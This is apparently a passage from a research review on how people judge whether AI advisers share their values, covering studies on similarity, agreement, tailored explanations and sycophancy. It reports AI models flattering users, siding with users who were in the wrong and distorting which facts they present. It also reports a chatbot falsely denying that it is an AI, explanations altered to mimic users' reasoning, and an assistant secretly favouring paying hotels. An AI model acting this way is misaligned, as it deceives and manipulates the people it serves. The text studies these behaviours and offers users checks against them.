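The word "autistic" led the models to tailor their advice to a stereotype, which may not have suited the person asking. The models also changed their advice when users stated a trait directly, such as having poor social skills. This suggests that users could describe their particular difficulty and what they want, with or without a diagnosis. The woman planning her return could tell her chatbot that she manages six hours on some days and hardly one on others, which gives it more information about her working week than the name of her illness would. Whether people trust the resulting advice more is untested.

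Liu and colleagues' interviewers wanted customization more than any other fix. They hoped the assistant would learn their style, and one said she would give more control to a model she had trained herself. None of them could try this. Customization could also remove some of what they valued. One interviewer wanted to delete any suggestion he hated so that "that question never comes again", but interviewers may dislike some questions that they have been avoiding.

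## Whether perceived alignment changes how people use AI advice

A user can feel that an AI shares her perspective and still ignore its advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, for example, people often refused to hand a task to any adviser, even one whose values matched theirs. Researchers can test whether similarity changes behaviour by recording what people decide before and after they see an AI's advice.

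### Who gives way in a disagreement

In an early experiment of this kind, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, 2023) gave people dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney. They randomly assigned participants to conditions that included no AI advice, advice from an AI with similar values, and advice from an AI with dissimilar values.

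The two main findings seem to conflict. The dissimilar AI had a larger effect on people's decisions overall, but people were more likely to defer to the similar AI when they disagreed with it.

Both can be true because an AI's recommendation can change a decision only when it differs from the person's choice, and a similar AI disagrees less often. These invented figures show how this could work over 100 dilemmas:

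| | Similar AI | Dissimilar AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the person | 10 | 50 |
| Decisions the person changes | 4 | 10 |
| Share of disagreements in which the person gives way | 40% | 20% |

In this example, the similar AI could at most match the other AI's overall effect, and only if people deferred to it in all 10 disagreements. The experiment by Eder and colleagues fits this pattern, since opinions moved further when the AI disagreed.

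People may give way to a similar AI at a higher rate without trusting it more, because it may disagree with them mainly on close calls, which they are readier to change. Suppose people give way to any AI on 40% of close calls and 15% of clear-cut cases. If the similar AI disagrees on 10 close calls, people change 4 of those 10 decisions, or 40%. If the dissimilar AI disagrees on the same 10 close calls and 40 clear-cut cases, they change 4 + 6 = 10 of 50, or 20%. These are the figures in the table, although people in this example treat the two AIs identically.

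Narayanan and colleagues concluded that the values the AI displayed through its recommendations caused the effect, not people's perception of the AI as similar to them. This could happen when a decision is a close call, or when a recommendation seems sensible on its merits. For example, someone who cares most about a patient's dependents might accept a recommendation that favours a parent without considering whether the AI shares her values.

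Similarity-attraction, salient value similarity and shared reality theory all depend on a person's impression of the other party. If Narayanan and colleagues are right, people can rely more on a similar AI without forming that impression, which is hard for these theories to explain. One experiment on kidney allocation does not refute the theories, which are mainly about liking and trust. Li and Xu also found that people preferred an adviser based on a chart of its values, before it had recommended anything. But researchers who find that people follow a similar AI more often can't assume that those people noticed the similarity.

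### Agreement as a substitute for checking

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) avoided the problem of close calls by giving everyone the same final questions and the same advice on them. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. They answered each question, saw the prediction of a machine learning model (a program that finds patterns in data), and could then change their answer.

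The first 20 questions were ones that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. Depending on the group, the model gave the same answer as most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Nobody learned which answers were right. All three versions of the model were equally accurate, but they made different mistakes:

| Agreed with most people on | Correct where most people were right (14 questions) | Correct where most people were wrong (6 questions) | Total correct |
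|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 questions | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| 8 questions | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Participants then answered 10 questions that people in the pilot study had felt unsure about. Those who had used the most agreeable version were the most willing to follow its advice. When the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer more often than people who had used the least agreeable version, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). They also thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable. But the most agreeable version had repeated every mistake that most people made on the first 20 questions, while the least agreeable one had avoided them all.

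In the second experiment, 466 people did the same task, but after the first 20 questions Lu and Yin told them how accurate the model had been, either 50% or 80%. As the competence view predicts, people then relied more on the more accurate model, and past agreement had no significant effect on their reliance.

Attitudes changed less than behaviour did. Among people who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more still rated it as more competent and reliable, but they switched to its answers slightly less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lu and Yin suggest that when people learn that a model that often contradicted them was usually right, they may start to doubt their own ability and follow it more.

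A third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure participants were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. People who had mostly agreed with the model on questions they felt sure about relied on it less when it contradicted them on other questions they felt sure about. For people who had mostly agreed with it on questions they felt unsure about, being contradicted on questions they felt sure about made no detectable difference. Less confident people may therefore ignore contradictions that would lead more confident people to rely on the model less. Because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, Lu and Yin restricted this analysis to 308 people with comparable levels of agreement.

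Agreement on uncertain questions also gave people more faith that the model would find the best answer when they could not. Lu and Yin speculate that this agreement made people think the model reasoned as they did. That would be perceived alignment in approach, but the survey did not ask about it.

A later test found much weaker effects. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. In the first half of the experiment, the algorithm agreed with each person on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. The level of agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the algorithm in the second half. Only people who had not learned the outcomes showed signs of relying on it more after five agreements than after one, and nine agreements did not increase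 reliance further.

The two studies may not conflict. Lu and Yin varied agreement on questions people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases chosen to be difficult. Participants were right on only 45% of these cases, so the algorithm's agreement with them was almost no evidence that it was accurate. Fogliato and colleagues also told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that events rated 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This gave participants less need to judge the algorithm by whether it agreed with them.

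Agreement made participants more confident in themselves. Without feedback on outcomes, those who had agreed with the algorithm on five hard cases rated their own predictive ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had agreed on one. Shared reality theory would predict both more confidence and more reliance on the source of agreement, but the more confident participants did not rely much more on the algorithm.

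In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people reversed their position to match the AI's in 21.0% of responses. In another 28.7%, they kept their position and held it more strongly after the AI confirmed it, an effect that researchers will miss if they count only changed answers. People also moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of responses, so some of the movement toward it may have been chance.

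These findings complicate the case for an AI that makes different mistakes from its user. Such an AI can correct more of the user's mistakes, but the user may be less willing to listen to it. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi similarly argue in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) that a decision aid with human-like errors may have benefits that one with complementary errors lacks.

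### Matching the user's reasons or only their vocabulary

An AI can also seem similar to its user because of how it explains its advice. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tested this in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* by changing an AI's explanations but not its predictions. Each of their 167 participants predicted one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date.

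Participants first made decisions without AI, which let the researchers estimate how much weight each person gave to different criteria. The researchers then blended these weights with the AI's own:

Weight shown = (1 − α) × AI's weight + α × user's weight

When α is 0, the explanation reflects the AI's criteria, and when α is 1, it reflects the user's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that education has a weight of 0.2 in the AI's income predictions and 0.8 in the user's. At α = 0.75, the explanation gives education a weight of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. The user would think that the AI had relied heavily on education, as she does, when it had given education a weight of only 0.2.

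People agreed with the AI's predictions more often when α was at least 0.75 in the income task and at least 0.25 in the dating task. The predictions were always the AI's original ones, so better advice cannot explain the increase. This is good evidence that an apparent match in approach can change what people do.

In the reoffending task, closer explanations raised trust and satisfaction but did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. People may be more cautious when a decision could affect someone's freedom, even if they like the explanation. After Yang and colleagues revealed that they had adjusted the explanations, 71.8% of participants objected to such adjustments in high-stakes decisions, and 95.2% said systems should disclose them.

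A match in vocabulary seems to have less effect on decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and said how confident they were in the experts.

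They then talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant had four versions, all making the same arguments. One gave contextualized answers, which mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. Another gave warm answers, with greetings, praise and emojis. The third did both, and the fourth did neither.

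In each group, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, or 54% to 60% of those who had first approved it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The study had no group that reconsidered without talking to an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway, but the imbalance suggests that the assistant's arguments had a large effect.

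Contextualized answers did not detectably change these decisions. The estimated effect was −0.036 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.205 to 0.132), so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. Contextualized answers made the neutral version of the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on the 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. The assistant that was both warm and contextualized was about as persuasive as the plain one.

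This experiment is a weak test of perceived alignment. A nurse who reads that flood sensors work like a ward's heart monitors has no reason to think the assistant shares her view of public spending. The assistant did not know what participants had decided and never agreed with them. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, made an AI appear to use people's own criteria, and people followed its advice more in two of the tasks. Matching a user's reasons may therefore matter more than matching their vocabulary, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

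Yazan and colleagues also measured competent trust (belief in the assistant's ability) and emotional trust (feeling comfortable relying on it). Only competent trust significantly predicted whether people ended up rejecting the budget, with a standardized coefficient of 0.209 (p = 0.040). Similarly, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and Hao (2026) found that people relied more on an AI if they thought well of its intellectual capabilities, but their opinion of its social capabilities did not predict greater reliance.

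These results favour the competence view, but the evidence from the flood experiment is fragile. The two kinds of trust shared about 60% of their variance, which makes their effects hard to separate. Participants also rated their trust after making their final decision, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just followed its advice. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed its advice more. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overestimated their ability to judge the advice.

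### Telling good advice from bad

Following an AI more often can improve people's decisions without improving their ability to judge its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that accepting everything from an accurate AI is mere compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

Suppose a user and a chatbot disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions. She ends up with the right answer whenever she accepts correct advice or rejects incorrect advice. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows how many questions she gets right:

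| How she treats the advice | If the chatbot is right on 12 | If the chatbot is right on 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of it, good or bad | 10 | 10 |
| Accepts three-quarters of it, good or bad | 11 | 9 |
| Accepts three-quarters of the good advice and a quarter of the bad | 15 | 15 |

If perceived alignment moves her from the first row to the second, she does better with a good chatbot and worse with a poor one, but her judgement is better only in the third row.

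The experiments resemble a move from the first row to the second. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, people who had agreed with the model more often then relied on it more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The adjusted explanations in Yang and colleagues' experiment concealed the AI's actual criteria, so they could hardly have improved people's judgement. If the user gives education too much weight and the explanation suggests that the AI does too, she loses a chance to notice that the AI reasons differently.

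Feeling aligned may also make people less likely to look for errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked people to judge AI reasoning that contained deliberate mistakes. Agreement with the AI's conclusion was the strongest predictor of trust, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more also detected fewer errors, and omissions were the hardest errors to detect. Agreement may have discouraged checking, or finding mistakes may have led people to reject the conclusion.

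People can benefit from AI advice without studying it closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose correctly 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% of the time after seeing the AI's suggestions and explanations. These participants had overlooked an attention test hidden in the explanations, although the researchers admit they hid it too well. The study also raises the question of whether people read explanations in detail only when an AI disagrees with them. If so, they will not read closely when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

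Common measures of reliance are poorly suited to detecting this problem. Switch rates and the appropriateness view cover only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagree, but a similar AI may do most of its harm when it shares the person's mistake. On the first 20 questions in Lu and Yin's experiment, the model that agreed with people most often confirmed all six of the mistakes that most people made, and neither measure would count these cases. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare how often people correct their mistakes after an AI confirms them with how often they do so when they reconsider without AI.

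Perceived alignment seems more likely to make people worse than better at telling good AI advice from bad, especially when they get little feedback, because they follow a similar AI's mistakes more readily and may check its reasoning less. No available evidence suggests that it helps. The evidence of harm is tentative because Lu and Yin varied how much the model agreed with participants but did not ask whether it felt similar to them, and the evidence on error detection is correlational. Telling people how accurate the AI is may remove much of its unearned influence, but they cannot tell from an overall accuracy figure which answers are wrong.

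Lu and Yin also warn that people who trust an AI on one kind of question may come to trust it on another. The woman planning her return to work knows her illness well, so she can judge whether a chatbot describes her bad weeks correctly. If it describes them correctly for a month, she may start to believe what it tells her about sick pay, which she knows little about. The chatbot's good record on her symptoms is weak evidence that it knows the sick pay rules, and she would do better to look them up.

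## Whether perceived alignment is evidence of actual alignment

The woman planning her return to work may feel that the chatbot is on her side only because of its tone and because it tends to agree with her. Some researchers argue that this feeling alone cannot justify trust, because a chatbot can produce it without serving her interests.

### Trust in competence and trust in alignment

Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google, separate two beliefs that make up a user's trust in an AI assistant. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the belief that it serves the user's interests and values. Users may trust or distrust the assistant's developer on the same two grounds, which gives the woman four things to ask about:

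| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Can it work out her sick pay correctly? | Does its plan protect both her job and her health? |
| The developer | Can the company build and test a system that gets sick pay right? | Does the company want the system to serve her, even when that costs it money? |

A company might sincerely want to protect a user's health but lack the skill to build an assistant that does so. In an example from Manzini and colleagues, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit their tastes, but its developer built it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The user might enjoy the holidays and so have no reason to suspect this.

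On this account, trust is justified when the user's evidence gives good reason for it. The woman's trust could therefore be unjustified even if the chatbot was aligned with her, because she could have been right by luck.

Manzini and colleagues think that users are badly placed to judge alignment. An assistant's friendly manner can make users feel that it shares their values. Its role can also mislead them. For example, someone who asks it for medical advice may expect a doctor's commitment to their health, although it has no professional duty to them. Users also can't see what the developer optimized the system to do or which safety checks the developer ran. The developer usually wants to please users, but it also wants to make a profit, and these aims can conflict.

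They therefore ask for evidence at three levels. The first is the assistant's design, where developers should test how people respond to the assistant as well as what it can do. The second is the developer's practices, such as publishing claims specific enough for others to disprove and making internal testers independent of the team that builds the product. The third is outside governance, in which auditors and regulators check the developer's work and users can seek redress.

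Each level makes up for a weakness in the one before. Design tests cannot cover everything people will do with an assistant, so the company has to keep monitoring it after release. But the company has a stake in what it reports, and Manzini and colleagues cite tobacco firms and Volkswagen as companies that betrayed their customers' trust. More evidence from all three levels leaves users with less to take on trust.

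Their argument is philosophical, and they describe the risks as speculative because the most capable assistants did not yet exist in 2024. It also leaves a practical gap, because an auditor could confirm that a chatbot handles sick pay correctly and takes no money from employers, but not whether six-hour days suit this particular woman.

### How training for approval weakens the evidence

If people rate a chatbot's replies more highly when it agrees with them, training it on those ratings will make it agree more, whether or not that helps them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding it too flattering. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, report that the company blamed its focus on short-term user satisfaction.

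This matters because felt alignment is good evidence only if misaligned systems seldom produce it. Imagine a user who thinks an AI is as likely to be aligned with her as not. The table, which uses invented figures, shows how far her impression should change her mind in three situations:

| Situation | Aligned AI feels aligned | Misaligned AI feels aligned | Chance it is aligned if it feels so | Chance it is aligned if it does not |
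|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment is easy to notice | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| The misaligned AI has learned to sound aligned | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| In addition, the aligned AI disagrees when it should | 70% | 80% | 47% | 60% |

In the second situation, her feeling of alignment is almost no evidence that the AI is actually aligned with her, though a feeling of misfit is still some evidence that it isn't. In the third, the aligned AI sometimes puts her off by contradicting her, so a feeling of alignment is slight evidence that the AI is not aligned. Experiments on sycophancy help show which situation is closest to real life, because they measure how people react to an AI that agrees with them and one that does not.

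### How much trust an agreeing AI gains

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI takes the user's side. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

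They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave GPT-4o one of two hidden instructions, either to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or to treat them as the opposite (wording from the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues). The table compares people who talked to the approving version with those who talked to the disapproving one.

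| Rating | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's capability (0 to 7) | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in the AI's morality (0 to 7) | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Quality of the replies (1 to 7) | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of using it again (1 to 7) | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Belief that they had been in the right (1 to 7) | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
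| Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |

The gains in trust are modest, and they don't reflect better judgement by the AI. Which side it would take was fixed before it received the story, so neither its approval nor its disapproval was evidence of who had behaved well. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show whether approval raised trust or disapproval lowered it.

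People also failed to recognize the approving AI as partial, calling it "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as the disapproving one. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference in perceived bias in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants saw chatbots that validated their opinions as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased, and they consistently chose to talk to the validating ones. If people use perceived bias to judge whether an AI is serving them honestly, they will tend to wrongly suspect the AI that challenges them rather than the one that validates them.

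*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) includes the missing comparison with an ordinary chatbot. It tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personalities. The "objective" one was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two others were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary one had no special instructions. On general-knowledge questions asked without pressure, all four were right 53% or 54% of the time. On a different set of questions, where a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

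Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. The objective version averaged 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. People also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures, perhaps because the ordinary version was already agreeable. On one test with two possible answers, the ordinary version took the user's stated side 72% of the time, while a neutral system would have done so about half the time.

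This looks like the third situation in the earlier table, in which the more dependable AI feels less aligned. But Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions and measured trust in separate conversations about opinions. Their instructions also changed both the chatbot's manner and its willingness to disagree. People may have disliked the way it contradicted them, in which case a more tactful version could be just as accurate and lose less trust.

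### When people notice flattery

Sycophancy can also reduce trust. Sun and Wang had 224 people in the US discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o. For half of them, the chatbot began with a balanced overview and then adopted their opinion, while for the other half it kept giving both sides. Within each half, it was either warm and full of praise or neutral and professional. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

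| Tone | Adopts the user's opinion | Keeps giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, with praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adopting people's opinions made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised them, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. A statistical analysis linked greater perceived authenticity to greater trust. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal but become suspicious when a chatbot both praises them and agrees with them.

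The evidence is fairly thin. The interaction between tone and agreement was only just significant (p = 0.033), and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the warm version 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral one 4.81. Praise also made the chatbot seem more like a social partner, which was associated with more trust. If the pattern holds, though, users who watch for flattery will miss the agreement most likely to mislead them, because it comes in a neutral tone. The woman might distrust a chatbot that calls her plan brilliant, but believe one that neutrally lists five reasons for the plan and none against it.

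People also lose trust when they can see that the agreement is false. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, one group used a model that went along with factual errors. They relied on it only 58% of the time, and their trust fell during the task, while trust rose in the group with an ordinary model. An employee could notice if a chatbot wrongly agreed with her about a date in her contract, but she would find it harder to notice if it wrongly agreed that her manager was being unreasonable.

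People also do not want as much agreement as they can get. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic version, which users found less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that the extra sycophancy made users less willing to use the chatbot again (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already offer about as much validation as people like. They also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

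### What agreement does to people's judgement

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an unearned feeling of alignment affected what people thought and did. People who talked to the approving AI became surer that they had been in the right and less willing to apologize or change. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had seen disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen approving ones.

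In another of these experiments, 801 people read advice about an imagined conflict, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They rated the supposed AI 1.09 points lower for moral trust than the supposed person, but its approval influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

One reason may be that an agreeing AI leaves things out. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts from their sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. An AI that doesn't validate people could therefore still distort their opinions by selecting which facts it tells them.

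*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how selected examples can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly. Suppose someone is trying to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers. The rule is that the numbers go up, but she thinks it is "even numbers that go up by two". An AI that picks examples to suit her theory shows her 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sequences fit the real rule as well as hers, so she grows more confident and never learns that she is wrong. An AI that picked at random from all sequences that fit the real rule would soon show her one that breaks hers, such as 3, 7, 40.

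The paper also reports an experiment in which people searched for a hidden rule with an AI's help. Those who used GPT without special instructions became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds. In the paper's account, the AI never says anything false, so checking each statement would not reveal the problem.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a pool of 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some people then talked to a chatbot before deciding, and the rest decided alone. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. On tasks with a correct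 answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

Of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation for the results is that even a biased adviser can mention something the user had not considered. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the benefit, but still did not leave people significantly further apart than those who had no chatbot.

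The two sets of findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI instructed to approve with one instructed to disapprove, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. The first comparison shows that an AI's approval can change people's judgement, and the second shows that a fairly agreeable chatbot can still be better than no advice. Agreement may also be riskier in personal conflicts than in investment decisions, because the AI gets only one side of the story and the user has an interest in being right. In Naveed and Fain's study, people changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions of the AI. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one.

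### When people judge a portrait of their own values

People might be better judges of alignment if they could see what an AI has inferred about them. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested this in *AI and My Values* with 20 people in their twenties, who exchanged messages over several weeks with a chatbot called Day. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to chat like a good friend. An AI then used the messages to map what each person talked about, answer questions as that person would, and fill in a 57-item questionnaire on their behalf, which produced a chart of 19 values. The participants had already completed the same questionnaire.

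| What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the map of their topics was accurate | 18 of 20 agreed |
| How closely answers based on their chats resembled their own | 77 on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Two unlabelled value charts, one from the AI and one from their own answers | 15 of 20 preferred their own |
| Whether AI can understand human values | 13 of 20 were convinced |

The AI's answers to the questionnaire matched people's own only moderately. It tended to overestimate how much they valued independence of thought and action and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Self-reports are an imperfect standard because people can be wrong about themselves, but most participants also preferred the chart based on their own answers without knowing which was which. Some may have recognized their answers.

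More people therefore accepted the AI than its accuracy justified. Fifteen people preferred their own chart and 13 left convinced that AI can understand values, so at least eight did both. These views are compatible, because an AI could understand people's values in general and still draw a poor chart of one person. But they show that people could be impressed by the AI without finding its chart more accurate than their own.

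Explanations may account for part of the gap. The AI gave a reason for each of its 57 answers and supported the topics on its map with passages from the chats. Such evidence can be accurate without supporting the conclusion. A similar system might tell the woman that she values achievement above health, because she mentioned her job in 18 of their 20 conversations. She could check the number and find it correct, but she talked about her job because she was using the chatbot to plan her return to work. One of Yun and colleagues' participants made the same objection to a portrait based on conversations about work, saying that "my job is just a certain part of my life".

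Values are also broad enough that people can recognize themselves in more than one description of them. For comparison, Yun and colleagues had the AI answer questions as each participant's opposite. These answers scored 25 out of 100 on personal questions that participants had written, but 42 on a general question about community and individual freedom. One participant rated both the AI's imitation of him and his supposed opposite highly, because each captured something he believed. A user who sees only one description of her values, along with a fluent argument for it, has no contrasting description to make her cautious.

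Yun and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may persuade people whether or not it is accurate, but they did not test this by attaching good explanations to wrong portraits. Yang, Kagawa and Baba came closer to such a test. In two of their three tasks, people agreed more often with an AI whose explanations falsely presented its criteria as matching their own.

Even if an AI described a person's values accurately, that would not show that it was aligned with that person. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its understanding of someone's values against their interests. However well Day understood its users, it falsely told one of them, "I'm not AI, I'm just Day". After the study, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies using this technology to build profiles of people's values.

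### Trust in the company behind the AI

If users can't see a system's aims, they may judge it by the company that made it. *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four randomized experiments on how trust passes from an AI's creator to the AI. More trust carried over when the creator could steer the system, and less when users could steer it or when it acted more autonomously.

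This is a sensible way to reason. If a company controls what a chatbot does, the company's motives are good evidence about the chatbot's behaviour. If the woman sets the chatbot's priorities herself, the company's motives should matter less, and if the chatbot acts on its own, neither her intentions nor the company's guarantee much about what it will do. But users may misjudge who is in control. The woman can tell a chatbot to put her health first and to base its plans on her worst days, and it may then feel like her own. The company can still change the underlying model overnight or give it instructions that she never sees. Being able to adjust a chatbot could therefore lead her to think less about the company, even though the company keeps most of the control.

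Trust in an AI can depend on the organization that uses it as well as the one that built it. In *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, Ghasemaghaei (2026) showed 349 employees a scenario in which an AI recommended whom to hire. When the recommendation contradicted the firm's stated hiring policy, employees were more likely to feel that the firm had broken an implied promise. Those who felt this way tended to trust the AI's integrity less and be less willing to follow its recommendation. The reaction was stronger when the firm had promised inclusive hiring than when it had promised to put performance first.

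Employees who saw the AI as less opaque were more likely to act on their trust in its integrity, but they also reacted more strongly to a broken promise. Transparency therefore gives people more reason to adjust their trust to what they find, rather than simply raising it.

Employees could see the conflict because they could compare the written policy with the AI's recommendation. Most chatbot users have no such specific promise to hold a company to, which supports the demand by Manzini and colleagues for claims that outsiders can disprove. But even if an AI's recommendations matched a firm's stated policy, that would not show that either serves the employees. If the woman's employer openly aimed to fill every absence quickly, an AI that recommended replacing her would be consistent with that aim.

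### What users can see that tests miss

Felt alignment is still some evidence of actual alignment. The woman knows best whether she would rather keep her old job or have an easier one, and no audit can settle that for her. Users can also notice faults that a general test is unlikely to cover. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study noticed that when the AI guessed about subjects he had never mentioned, it assumed he ranked technology and mathematics above everything else. Others objected that it missed cultural nuances. The people with aphasia and chronic illness in earlier studies also spotted misreadings that only they could have recognized.

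A specific complaint is better evidence than a vague sense of misfit, which an honest AI can cause by disagreeing. "It annoys me" could describe a flatterer or a good critic, but "it keeps planning for a recovery I have told it I won't have" identifies an error that the woman can point to and the developer can look for in other conversations.

Ignoring such complaints also has drawbacks. Manzini and colleagues point out that distrust may be concentrated in groups that earlier technologies have harmed, and that these groups could then miss out on systems that would serve them well. A developer that dismissed their sense of misfit as just a feeling would lose their trust, along with information it needs to become trustworthy.

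### Checks that a user can run

Researchers detect sycophancy by changing something that should not affect an AI's answer and seeing whether the answer changes. Users can do much the same. The table gives three of the tests Naveed and Fain used and how often each version of their chatbot showed the warning sign.

| What the user does | Warning sign | Objective | Ordinary | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
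| Describes a dispute from each side in turn | It clears both sides of blame | 19% | 25% | 63% |
| Adds "I really like" to a request for feedback | The feedback becomes more positive | 65% | 95% | 90% |
| Adds "I wrote" to a request for feedback | The feedback becomes more positive | 64% | 80% | 81% |

On the two feedback tests, a chatbot unaffected by the remark would score about 50%, so the remark influenced even the objective version. A single result proves little, because in some disputes neither side is to blame, and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The woman could describe her disagreement about working hours as if she were her manager, and repeat the test a few times. She should use a new conversation with any memory feature switched off, because the chatbot may otherwise have information about which side is hers.

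She can also challenge an answer she knows is right, without giving a reason. In Naveed and Fain's tests, simply questioning an answer led the objective version to make an incorrect change 4.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the strongly sycophantic version. A chatbot that abandons the correct notice period because she seems doubtful would probably abandon a sound medical warning for the same reason.

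Sycophancy that works by selection requires a different check. Before she accepts a plan, she could ask what facts would make it a bad one, then look for those facts outside the conversation. She could also ask the chatbot to argue for the opposite plan. If both arguments sound equally convincing, then how convincing they sound is not a reason to believe either one.

To test whether a chatbot represents her priorities accurately, a user should write them down before the chatbot describes them, because a fluent description may change how she sees herself. She could then make up several new choices, such as one between a shorter commute and more flexible hours, record her decisions, and have the chatbot predict them. In a similar test, Fell's household energy agents matched their owners' decisions only inconsistently.

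A chatbot could pass all of these checks and still act against its user's interests. The holiday assistant that favours paying hotels might argue both sides of a dispute fairly, stand by correct answers and predict its user's tastes perfectly, but she still wouldn't know about the payments. She could compare its prices with those elsewhere, but only the company's records would show why it chose a particular hotel, and only an auditor or a regulator could inspect them.
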